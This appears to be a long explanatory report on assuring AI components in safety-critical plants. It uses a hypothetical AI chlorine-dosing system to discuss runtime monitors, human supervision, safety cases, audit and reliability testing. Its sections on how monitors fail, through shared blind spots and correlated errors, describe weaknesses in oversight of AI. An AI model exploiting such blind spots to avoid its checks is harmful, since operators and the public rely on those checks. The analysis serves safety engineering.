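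A controller's good record comes mostly from runs that started in normal conditions, but here it would take over only after something had already gone wrong.

Winther and Fredriksen would let the AI keep learning in service, since both designs treat it as a black box. Adelard would allow this only where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might later do. Adelard's caution seems justified for the design without a separate safety function, because a model that keeps changing could start making errors that the monitor was not built to catch.

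Adelard also doubts that a job that needed AI will often have a conventional fallback, so in most cases a person has to take over. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two papers cover different uses. A model that fine-tunes the chlorine dose improves on a working controller, which can take over again, whereas a model that finds cracks in images may have no conventional predecessor.

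### Checking the AI against physics

A conventional model of the plant's physics can sometimes check the AI's decision before anyone acts on it. At the water works, engineers could use a standard approximation for how chlorine decays:

C = D × e^(−kt)

In the formula C = De^(−kt), D is the chlorine dose, C is the chlorine left after t minutes, and k is the rate at which the water uses it up. Suppose the AI component requests a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre, the water takes 60 minutes to reach the outlet, and at least 0.5 milligrams per litre must remain. If k is 0.01 per minute, the formula gives 0.82, so the monitor accepts the dose. In a storm, dirtier water might raise k to 0.03. The same dose would then leave only 0.25, so the monitor should reject it.

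The check works only if the engineers know the value of k in a storm. If they estimated it from the same storm-free records that trained the AI, the formula would still predict 0.82 and the monitor would approve the dose. (All these figures are illustrative.)

This kind of check is most useful when a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Adelard's examples are modelling an AI's design and testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant. An AI that proposed 99 bad designs and one excellent one could still be worth using if the simulation reliably identified the excellent one.

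### When the monitor is too strict

A monitor that rejected everything would be safe but would make the AI useless. Engineers therefore have to set its boundary wide enough for the AI to be useful and narrow enough to keep the plant safe. For instance, they could restrict the AI to inputs they had already tested, but they would lose its ability to handle new ones.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures of this trade-off. Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful performance lost. Safety gain is negative if the monitor makes the system more dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that a monitor that intervenes too readily can cause unsafe behaviour in the wider system. For example, a self-driving car whose monitor made it brake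 for every shadow would be more likely to be hit from behind.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model made an error on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic runway images that it had not seen in training. The researchers then added three monitors. The first checked that the aircraft's position and angle were within the range for a normal landing, the second compared image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third looked for unusual values inside the model.

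Each monitor alone caught between a fifth and a quarter of the errors. Together they caught 48%, but they also rejected 31% of the whole set of images even though the model had read them correctly. In all, the monitors rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model was still wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% without any monitors.

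Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with this effect on availability are not yet good enough for safety-critical systems. They chose fairly simple monitors to illustrate each type and applied a strict definition of a correct detection. Images are also much harder to check than a chlorine reading. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that combining several weak monitors produces a strong one.

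### The errors that a monitor cannot see

The usual argument for a monitor is that the AI and the monitor are unlikely to fail together. Suppose the AI component chooses a dangerous dose once in 100 demands, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 dangerous doses. If the two fail independently, a dangerous dose gets through once in 100,000 demands (1/100 × 1/1,000).

Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous doses look normal to the monitor, so that it never catches them. The chance that a dangerous dose gets through is

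p × (b + (1 − b) × m)

where p is the chance that the AI chooses a dangerous dose, b is the share of those doses that look normal to the monitor, and m is the chance that the monitor misses one of the others. With these figures, the result is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 1.1 in 10,000. That is 11 times the original figure, and the doses that look normal account for ten-elevenths of it.

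| Illustrative change | Dangerous doses that get through per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| AI and monitor fail independently | 1 |
| 1% of dangerous doses look normal to the monitor | 11 |
| The same, with a monitor ten times better at catching the rest | 10.1 |
| The same as the second row, but only 0.5% look normal | 6 |
| The same as the second row, but the AI is wrong half as often | 5.5 |

Making the monitor ten times better at catching ordinary errors hardly helps. The company would gain far more by finding out why some dangerous doses look normal, perhaps by adding a different kind of sensor. It would also gain from a more reliable model, so evidence about the AI component matters even in a system built to tolerate its errors.

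A figure of 1% could easily be too optimistic, because the chlorine model is most likely to choose badly during a storm, when a normal reading can also be misleading. If half of all dangerous doses came in storms and the analyser missed all of those, about one demand in 200 would end with a dangerous dose reaching the public, and the monitor would only roughly halve the risk. The intake switch is valuable because it acts on cloudiness and temperature, not on the chlorine reading.

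Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the two failure rates "simplistic", because nobody can validate the assumption that the failures are independent. They also warn about monitors that share the AI's perception errors. If a car's monitor checks the planned route only against obstacles the AI detected, it will approve a route through a pedestrian the AI missed. The remedies in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* include running the monitor on a different computer system, which protects against a computer fault but not against fog that blinds both sets of sensors.

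A company can try to measure the monitor's blind spot by feeding it dangerous outputs and counting how many it accepts. But its engineers can only test dangerous outputs they have thought of, and they probably designed the monitor with the same ones in mind.

### People as the safeguard

People who supervise an AI component can have blind spots too, especially if their only information comes from the AI's own display. Adelard describes three degrees of supervision: the AI acts only when a person asks it to, a person approves all decisions or only the most important ones, or a person watches and steps in when necessary. Closer supervision catches more errors but slows the system, and approving each decision may be impractical when decisions come quickly or in large numbers.

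People rely on AI too much for several reasons. They may assume that a model that handles easy cases well will also handle hard ones, or that it has considered everything they know. They may also doubt their own ability to do a complex task. Staff can also go on trusting a model with a good reputation after data drift has made it worse. Adelard quotes a 2024 warning from the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US that a complacent supervisor is "no longer an effective backup".

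Handing control to a person also adds risk. The safety driver in a self-driving car has to notice that the car is driving badly, take control and stop it before it hits anything. The staff at the water works have a much easier task, since the analyser gives them 50 minutes' warning and they need at most 20. Someone who would be a poor safeguard in the car might therefore be a good one at the water works.

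Supervisors can also intervene when they shouldn't. Adelard notes that an AI that plans several steps ahead may begin with a move that looks like a fault, and a person who interrupts it halfway could leave the plant in a worse state than either would have chosen. Winther and Fredriksen leave human behaviour out of their paper, which is a serious gap if, as Adelard expects, the fallback is usually a person.

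### Plants without a safe state, and slow harms

Safeguards of this kind need a safe state in which to put the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a sequence of responses in nuclear plants that starts with ordinary control, moves to a system that limits departures from normal operation, and ends with shutdown. They also point out that shutdown can be complex. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the plant still needs working pumps or some other means of cooling. A waterworks can close its outlet, but hospitals and fire crews have no water once its reservoir is empty. Grid operators cannot cut off a city's power without endangering people who depend on it.

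For plants without a separate safety function, Winther and Fredriksen say that their approach also depends on whether the monitor can switch controllers before the plant becomes unsafe. Chlorinated water takes an hour to reach the outlet, but some power grid faults develop in a fraction of a second.

A conventional device often cannot judge outputs such as written advice. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking systems that produce such outputs will often require more AI, and they want the checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. A company that used such a checker would still have to show that an AI component was reliable, although checking an answer may be easier than producing one.

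Monitors are also poorly suited to detecting harms that build up slowly. Chlorine reacts with natural matter in river water to form by-products, some of which may raise the risk of cancer over many years. A model that always dosed near the top of its permitted range might never set off an alarm, yet expose the town to more of these by-products than the old controller did. The company would have to compare long-run averages to notice this.

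Loss of staff skill is just as gradual, and no single day's data would show it. Adelard suggests using AI as a second check on decisions that people make, with an alert when the two disagree and the person keeping the final say. It warns that staff may come to rely on the check, let the AI take over the task and then lose the skill, even though this looks like one of the safest uses of AI. The company could have staff run the works without the AI on some shifts, but would lose the benefit of the AI during those hours. If it never did so, it might discover only in an emergency that nobody on duty could set the dose by hand.

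## The case for combining them: independent audit of a safety case

A fourth group would have the operating company write a safety case and an independent body examine it, because each method makes up for a weakness in the other. In the safety case for the hypothetical water works, the company argued that staff could stop the supply before underdosed water left the site, and offered timed night drills as evidence. If nobody ran those drills, the water would be less safe, but the written argument would be just as convincing. An auditor who asked for the drill records would discover that the drills had not taken place.

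The auditor in the earlier example had the opposite problem, because the company's three claims gave her no reason to question what a chlorine reading means. A safety case would have shown her that the company took a normal reading to mean the water was safe, and she could have asked a water chemist whether that is always true. Companies that rely on monitors and limits need the same check, since the limiter in the plant may be set to a different maximum from the one in the safety case.

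### The ExamAI proposal

The German project ExamAI developed a version of this view for industrial machinery. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) propose that auditors certify an autonomous machine by examining an argument that it is safe. Both work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute.

Auditing against safety standards has a weakness. A typical standard has tables of suitable development measures for each safety integrity level, and an auditor can check that the manufacturer applied them, but the manufacturer's documents do not explain why those measures make the machine safe. The standard's writers assumed they would, because they expected safety functions to be simple, like a light barrier that stops a machine when someone reaches in. Steering a mobile robot around people is not a simple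 safety function, so the robot's maker could follow every table and still sell a dangerous robot. A safety case sets out the reasoning for why the machine is safe, so an auditor can check that reasoning for gaps.

Adler and Klaes doubt that standards bodies could solve the problem by writing new tables for AI. Existing standards do not state how effective their software measures are, so nobody can tell whether a proposed measure for AI is as effective. The strictest integrity level also allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but models for common classification tasks make an error once in every 10 to 1,000 cases, which is at least ten times too often.

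They would instead give every company the same outline for its argument. The company would have to show that:

1. conventional software could hardly do the model's job;
2. the rest of the machine limits the consequences of the model's errors as far as reasonably practicable;
3. the developers have made each dangerous kind of error as unlikely as is reasonably practicable;
4. the remaining probability of error meets a set target.

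The company would also attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to its claims and keep taking them while the system is in service. At the water works, it could count how often the analyser catches a wrong dose. If the analyser caught one every week, the claim that the AI component seldom chooses a wrong dose would be false, even if earlier tests had supported it.

The project discussed the idea with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, who raised a serious difficulty. Two auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on the same safety case, but there are no agreed criteria for accepting one. Some published procedures explain how to examine a case without stating when to approve it. Researchers have devised ways to calculate confidence in an argument, but a review cited by Adler and Klaes found no plausible justification for using these methods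 to decide which critical systems to deploy. Checklists can also be faster and cheaper because they require less reasoning.

The project therefore recommended trial sites where companies could test the approach, and support for organisations that cannot afford to help write standards. It also called for safety engineers to rely less on checklists and for AI developers to work more rigorously. These were reasonable next steps in 2022, but a workshop discussion is weak evidence that the method works on a real machine.

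### Safety cases in frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues start from auditing and reach a similar position. They want auditors to learn from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers use hazard analysis and safety cases. At the second of their four assurance levels and above, the auditor would read the AI developer's unredacted safety cases. She would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests to check whether the developer had run them as described, and check that the model she examined was the one in use.

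They also call for research towards an "organizational safety and security case", which would combine evidence about a company's models, computing hardware and management into a single account of its risks. An operating company has an easier task, because it can limit its safety case to one plant.

Adler and Klaes make the safety case the main thing the auditor judges, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat it as one source of evidence among several. An auditor who judges only the written case may miss what it leaves out, but one who treats it as just another document might never decide whether its argument holds. At a dangerous plant, the auditor would need to judge the argument and also look beyond it, using the case to decide what to test and talking to staff to learn what it omits.

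### Who should do the checking

The checker could be a state regulator, an independent engineering assessor or a commercial auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union, divide the work between public and private bodies. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing when failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is costly and the evidence is sensitive. They also tend to do more in industries with a few large companies, where the number of audits is manageable.

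Cybersecurity at nuclear plants scored highest on these and related factors, averaging about 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. Public bodies there judge the evidence themselves and can demand information at any time. Power grid cybersecurity scored 1.9, and its public body seeks information only if it suspects a problem. Company accounts scored 1.4, and private firms do most of the auditing. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that the public bodies have about 40 staff for this work in nuclear cybersecurity, 1,800 in aviation and fewer than 30 for the power grid.

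Stein and colleagues also compare the typical strengths and weaknesses of four kinds of checker:

| Checker | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Answers to the public and can compel access | Cannot expand quickly, and builds expertise mainly when the public cares about the risk |
| Specialist appointed by a public body | Must do good work to be chosen again | Depends on slow tendering, and may lack clearance to see sensitive material |
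| Specialist chosen by the audited company | Has expertise and is easy to hire | Has a reason to be lenient in order to be chosen again |
| The company's own auditors | Know the product and have full access | Serve the company's interests |

On this view, an engineering consultancy chosen by the company it checks has the same conflict of interest as an accounting firm. A checker's professional training helps her find faults, but the way she is appointed affects whether she has a reason to report them.

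Different bodies can also develop the audit method, collect the evidence and judge it. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. AI in a control loop currently meets neither condition. Water was not among the nine regimes, but their reasoning suggests how to divide the work there. A regulator could set the method, appoint engineers from an approved pool to examine each safety case, and judge the most dangerous cases itself. Commercial auditors could check calibration certificates and drill records, since this takes less specialist knowledge.

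The comparison describes how these regimes work but does not measure whether they prevent accidents. Its nuclear example is about cybersecurity, not reactor safety. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because this avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. Stein and colleagues favor the same arrangement for management audits and most security audits, but want public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive tests of advanced models.

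### Skills, and the UK's plan for a profession

An assessor of an AI safety case has to understand both hazards and trained models. Adler and Klaes report shortages in safety assurance and in data science, and describe people with a strong background in both as extremely rare. A team can combine the skills, as Brundage and colleagues propose, but its members still have to understand one another. For example, they may find a fault only if the data scientist mentions that the training data included no storms and the chemist explains why storms matter.

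The UK government wants to build a profession to do this kind of work. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put the UK AI assurance market at more than 520 companies contributing about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assurers were a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap identified four obstacles: doubtful quality, scarce skills, poor access to information and the pace of change in AI.

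Quality was hard to judge because nobody had settled what good AI assurance looks like. When the roadmap appeared, the UK's accreditation service did not accredit the existing certifications for AI assurance, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a blog post by wildandempty, lists three remedies the government considered: recognised credentials for people, certification of methods and accreditation of firms.

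In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to carry out much of the plan, as BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium, whose other members include the accreditation service, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. Its initial term is one year. Its tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurers need, and map the information assurers need about the systems they examine.

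All three tasks were still under way in September, and the field had no professional body to set and uphold standards, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory had by then launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make different assurers' results comparable. A water company choosing someone to examine its safety case therefore has little more to guide its choice than it had a year earlier.

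The plan may also produce the wrong kind of specialist for this job. Burges Salmon's summary of the skills in demand covers machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards, but not hazard analysis, though techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists sector-specific knowledge among the skills in short supply. If certification begins with AI auditing, as techUK expects, regulators of dangerous plants would probably have to add their own engineering requirements. That would fit Buckley's view that existing sector regulators are best placed to deal with AI in infrastructure.

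### Getting evidence from suppliers

Buckley writes that most infrastructure companies buy their AI instead of building it. The supplier then holds much of the evidence and may regard its model and training data as trade secrets. Adler and Klaes suggest splitting the safety case into modules. Each supplier guarantees a property of its component and states the assumptions behind the guarantee, and the buyer shows that those assumptions hold. In their example, an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, on the assumption that clothing does not hide it. No other component can ensure this, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear.

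Suppose the water company had bought its dosing model. With invented figures, part of the safety case might look like this:

| Module | Guarantee | Assumptions | How the water company supports them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing model | It requests at least the minimum safe dose | The water is above 3°C and no cloudier than a stated limit, and the sensors are accurate | It installs the intake switch and uses the guarantee for the sensors |
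| Turbidity sensors | Readings are within 5% of the true value | Staff clean the sensors every week | It keeps cleaning records and makes surprise checks |
| Intake switch | It closes the intake before unsuitable water enters | The switch has power and moves freely | It installs a backup supply and tests the switch every month |

The supplier could show the buyer only its guarantees and assumptions and keep secret the reasoning that connects them. Adler and Klaes warn that this has limits, because people with different knowledge notice different faults. A water chemist might notice that the supplier had tested the model only on soft water, but not if the supplier hid the tests. An independent assessor could examine the secret material on the buyer's behalf. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it at the supplier's premises under a strict confidentiality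 agreement, or having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

UK security bodies face the same problem when they buy AI. *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* (CETaS, 2024), a report from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, found that outsourcing can reduce a buyer's oversight of how its AI is designed and built. It proposes a "system card", a structured document that records evidence on matters such as legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security. It also recommends contract clauses that oblige the supplier to share this information. A buyer has the most power to insist on these clauses before it signs.

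Small utilities may have little power even then. If several asked for the same evidence, a supplier could prepare it once for all of them, and Buckley expects reusable evidence to cut costs for both sides. But the supplier can reuse only its own guarantees, so each utility would still have to show that the assumptions behind them hold at its plant. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the UK consortium will also consider technical ways to give auditors access to AI systems, or government-backed guidelines on sharing information.

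If a company's supplier refuses, the company can still treat the model as unknown and rely on the limits and monitors around it, as long as simple devices can check what the model does.

### The intelligent customer, and who is liable

However much a supplier discloses, someone at the operating company has to understand it. UK nuclear regulators call a company that can do this an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this capability as being able to recognise when the company needs outside work, then specify the work, set suitable standards for it, supervise it and judge the result.

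The duty extends to the safety case itself. If contractors write it, the company must make sure that they are competent and use the right method and data. Its own staff must know enough to challenge the analysis and to lead in presenting the argument to the regulator, even if they could not do the analysis themselves. ONR holds the company's board ultimately responsible for this, and expects the company to plan for the loss of any specialist contractor it depends on.

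ONR points to past failures as reasons for these demands. It says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to problems in building nuclear plants at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, to the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and to the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

A nuclear company that buys a language model would need staff who know which wrong answers could affect safety, how the supplier tested for them, and whether the latest update has made those tests out of date. These staff would not need to be able to train a model. Without them, the company could not tell a good safety case from a bad one, and hiring an auditor would only give it a second opinion it could not assess.

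The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes a licensed company responsible for nuclear safety. The company must ensure that it meets the conditions of its licence, and it cannot delegate this duty to contractors. In its *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, a draft of its AI guidance, the British energy regulator Ofgem likewise calls it a well-established principle that "an organisation cannot outsource responsibility or accountability" for safety.

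The rule also makes practical sense, because a supplier does not decide how many people work the night shift and cannot close the river intake. If the water company could pass its liability to the supplier, it would have less reason to check that the model suited its river. UK health and safety law also places duties on anyone who designs or supplies articles for use at work. A contract may let the company recover some of its losses from a supplier or a careless auditor, but neither a contract nor a favourable audit would relieve the company of its duty to keep the plant safe.

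### When the company pays the auditor

Critics fear that an auditor paid by the company will check that a safety case is complete but not whether it is true. Stein and colleagues' comparison supports the worry about the auditor's motive, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. Safety cases may make the problem worse. False accounts can be exposed by finding that a bank balance does not exist, but there are no agreed criteria for accepting a safety case, so an auditor who approves a weak one can say that she found it persuasive.

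Part of the answer is to change who appoints and pays auditors. A regulator could do both, using fees charged to the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial ties to clients and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They propose a non-profit body, like the one that oversees US accounting firms, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures make it easier for auditors to report problems, but do not ensure that they look for them.

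The auditor's instructions could require her to do more than read documents. She could repeat some of the company's tests and run others of her own. At the water works, she could dose a sample of cold, cloudy river water until the analyser gave a normal reading, then have a laboratory test it for live pathogens. She could also publish the strongest doubts she found and the company's replies, so that another engineer could see how thoroughly she had looked. Safety performance indicators would later expose some false claims, but they would be slow to reveal a fault that appears only in rare storms.

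Even an honest and capable auditor can miss a hazard, because she begins with the company's account of its plant. If that account does not mention storms, she may not think of them either. To avoid this, a separate team could do its own hazard analysis before reading the company's. But this would repeat some of the most skilled work in the safety case, which few people can do.

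## Can testing show that an AI component fails rarely enough?

The safety case for the hypothetical water works claims that the AI component seldom chooses a wrong chlorine dose. Examiners will want to know how seldom, and how the company can tell. The company can test the component many times and count its mistakes, which is enough to support modest claims about everyday conditions. But showing that the component meets the failure rates engineers demand of protective equipment would take more tests than most companies could run, and the problem is worse for trained models.

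### The safety integrity bands

IEC 61508 grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. It limits the probability of failure on demand for functions that act only occasionally, such as a reactor trip, and the number of failures per hour for functions in frequent or constant use.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or constant use |
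|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the standard has no level 0, so equipment that fails more than once in ten demands cannot serve as a safety function under it. The target for conventional software is often well below level 4. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions a software-based primary safety subsystem with a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, which was less strict than the target for its hardwired backup.

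These limits apply to the complete safety function, including its hardware. The standard gives no figure for software alone and relies on suitable development techniques instead. Software does not wear out, and a frozen model like the one at the water works always gives the same output for the same inputs. Its failures look random only because nobody knows when it will receive an input that it handles badly. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore describes the model and its inputs together, and the same model could have a different rate on another river.

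### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each demand. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need a run of passes so long that a component failing at rate p would complete it no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

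n ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a component's failure probability is below 1 in 100 per demand takes about 300 test demands without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. In general, the test requires about 3/p demands without a failure, where p is the claimed limit, or 4.6/p for 99% confidence. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95% requirement rises to about 4.7/p, so testers aiming for 1 in 1,000 would need roughly 1,700 extra demands.

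Even a perfect component has to pass 3,000 demands to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000, because a component that fails once in 500 on average could also pass the first 300.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation that it would take 275 million miles of driving without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of about one death per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements that would take an infeasible amount of failure-free testing to demonstrate. Other evidence, such as analysis of the design, can make up some of the shortfall, but according to the same paper, how to combine it with test results in a statistically sound way is an open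 question.

### Testing the chlorine component

Suppose the AI component sets a new dose every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year. A river seldom changes much in 15 minutes, so most of those doses nearly repeat the previous test, and a year without a wrong dose does not show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If conditions change enough to create a new test once a day, the year provides only 365 tests. Two severe storms in that year would provide only two tests of how the component handles such storms.

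| Claimed failure rate | Demands needed without a failure | Time at one independent demand a day | Time at two storms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 month | 15 years |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months | 150 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 1,500 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | 15,000 years |

The company could show within a year that the component gets the dose wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 days, provided the year was typical. It would need 15 years to make even the weakest claim about storms. Under IEC 61508, constant dosing would probably count as continuous use, and demonstrating even level 1 would then take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years.

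A simulator could produce 30,000 storms overnight, but the company would still have to show that the storms were realistic. Several works could pool their results if they used the same frozen model and their rivers posed similar problems.

With other AI components, judging the outputs may take longer than running the tests. Adelard notes that a person often has to decide the right output for each case or review the component's output afterwards. At two minutes a case, an expert would need 1,000 hours to judge 30,000 cases.

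### Why trained models strain the assumptions

The calculation is valid only if its assumptions hold. In a mailing-list discussion of self-driving cars, Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) noted that this kind of inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it will change. It also assumes that the tests are independent and typical of real demands.

Even in careful studies, the tests may not be independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each use of an image classifier as a separate test, but concedes that this is "only approximate, at best" because successive uses may be linked. According to the calculations in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, an assessor who assumes independence can become far too confident as passes accumulate. If the assessor instead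 allows for the worst plausible links between tests, confidence grows more slowly, peaks and may then fall, because a very long run of passes is also what one would expect if the tests were nearly copies of each other.

Rare conditions cause a different error. Suppose the chlorine component fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary demands but on 1 in 10 storm demands, and storms make up 0.1% of the total. Its overall failure rate is

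0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. If the company's test records contain no storms, testers will see only the ordinary rate and will think the component twice as reliable as it is. If a change upstream later raises the share of storm-like water to 2%, the overall rate becomes about 1 in 480. The model is exactly the same, but it now fails ten times as often.

An AI component's failure rate depends on how often it receives each kind of input, so data drift can invalidate a test result even if the software hasn't changed. Adelard says that a description of the component's operating environment must include how often each kind of input occurs, as well as the limits on those inputs. Conventional software is less sensitive to changes in input frequency because its designers intend it to work equally well across the whole permitted range.

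Retraining weakens the evidence more, because it in effect creates a new component with no test record. If the water company retrained its model every three months, each version would face at most about 90 independent demands in service, and passing all 90 would support a claim of no better than 1 failure in 30 demands. Replacing a sensor or changing the treatment process can also make old test data irrelevant, even if the model stays the same.

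Developers may also be tempted to retrain a model until it passes, which can let an unreliable model through by chance. A component that fails on average once in 100 demands has about a 5% chance of completing a 300-demand test without a failure. If developers retrained it 20 times without improving it and ran a fresh test each time, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one version passed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a stricter rule from 1997 for software that fails a test. Assessors keep the failure and the earlier passes on the record, assume that the repair made no difference, and calculate how many more demands the software must pass. Even this rule may be too lenient for a trained model, since retraining can make it worse.

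### Adelard's finding

In March 2026 Adelard concluded that it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to achieve the reliability of conventional software, whether reliability is measured per demand or per year. It said that for all but the simplest applications, available technology effectively cannot overcome the difficulty of defining correct behaviour and the limits of testing.

Testing alone cannot show that conventional software is extremely reliable either, but engineers can also examine its code, and sometimes keep the program so simple that it may contain no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is already 70% confident that a reactor protection system is free of faults. Passing tests then strengthens a belief that already has other support, although doubts about whether the tests are independent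 of one another limit how strong it can become.

Testers cannot reasonably start with 70% confidence that a large trained model never makes a mistake. They have to start with very little, so almost all their confidence must come from the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that methods that treat a learned component as a black box, including random tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, provide "very low confidence". Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are slightly more hopeful. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, they propose extensions to conventional methods that together "may go some way" towards closing the gap.

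Adelard's finding is an expert judgement about present methods, not an experimental result, and it makes an exception for simple applications. The chlorine model might be small enough for engineers to prove that its dose never falls below a minimum, which no number of tests could establish. For most other models, a higher score would not overturn the finding, because the main obstacle is the lack of evidence about untested inputs.

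### The doubt that remains

Even a well-supported safety claim may be wrong. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) argue that assessors should include this possibility in their risk estimates. The 737 MAX is one of their examples, so their argument covers conventional systems as well as AI.

The method appears in an earlier paper by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Suppose an assessor has confidence P that the failure rate is no higher than a claimed low value, L. If the claim is wrong, the assessor is sure that the rate is no higher than H. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

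P × L + (1 − P) × H

In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is 1 in a billion and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. In the worst case these beliefs allow, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

Suppose the water company is 90% confident that its component fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but concedes that it might fail once in 10 if that claim is wrong. The formula gives about 1 in 100. Tightening the claim to 1 in 100,000 would barely change this. Separate evidence that the component fails no more than once in 100 demands, even if the first claim is wrong, would help much more, improving the result to about 1 in 900. Bishop and colleagues call such evidence a "fall-back" argument, and it suits AI components because a modest claim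 needs relatively few tests.

Safe operation gradually reduces the doubt. With 80% initial confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, an assessor would need 1,000 accident-free demands before accepting even 1 in 10,000. The method's weakness is that P and H are judgements. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, so that assessors have something better than intuition to rely on. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) stressed that honest and expensive analyses can also be wrong, so the problem is not human wickedness.

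### Why auditors can use smaller samples

The auditor at the water works needed a sample of only 59 alarms because she accepted a much higher error rate, 5%. Her calculation was the same as the one for testing (3/0.05 is 60). An error rate of 5%, or 1 in 20, would fall in the weakest safety integrity band.

She could accept it because a few late responses among 400 may fall below her materiality threshold. Small errors in a set of accounts can also cancel out, and the company can correct them afterwards. Safe doses of chlorine do not cancel out a dangerous one, and nobody can correct a dangerous dose once people have drunk the water.

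The auditor also had a complete list of past alarms to sample from. Someone testing the AI component needs to know how it will handle next winter's demands, and no list of those exists. Audit sampling therefore works well for checking whether staff followed a procedure, but poorly for showing that a model will rarely fail.

### Failure rates of general-purpose models

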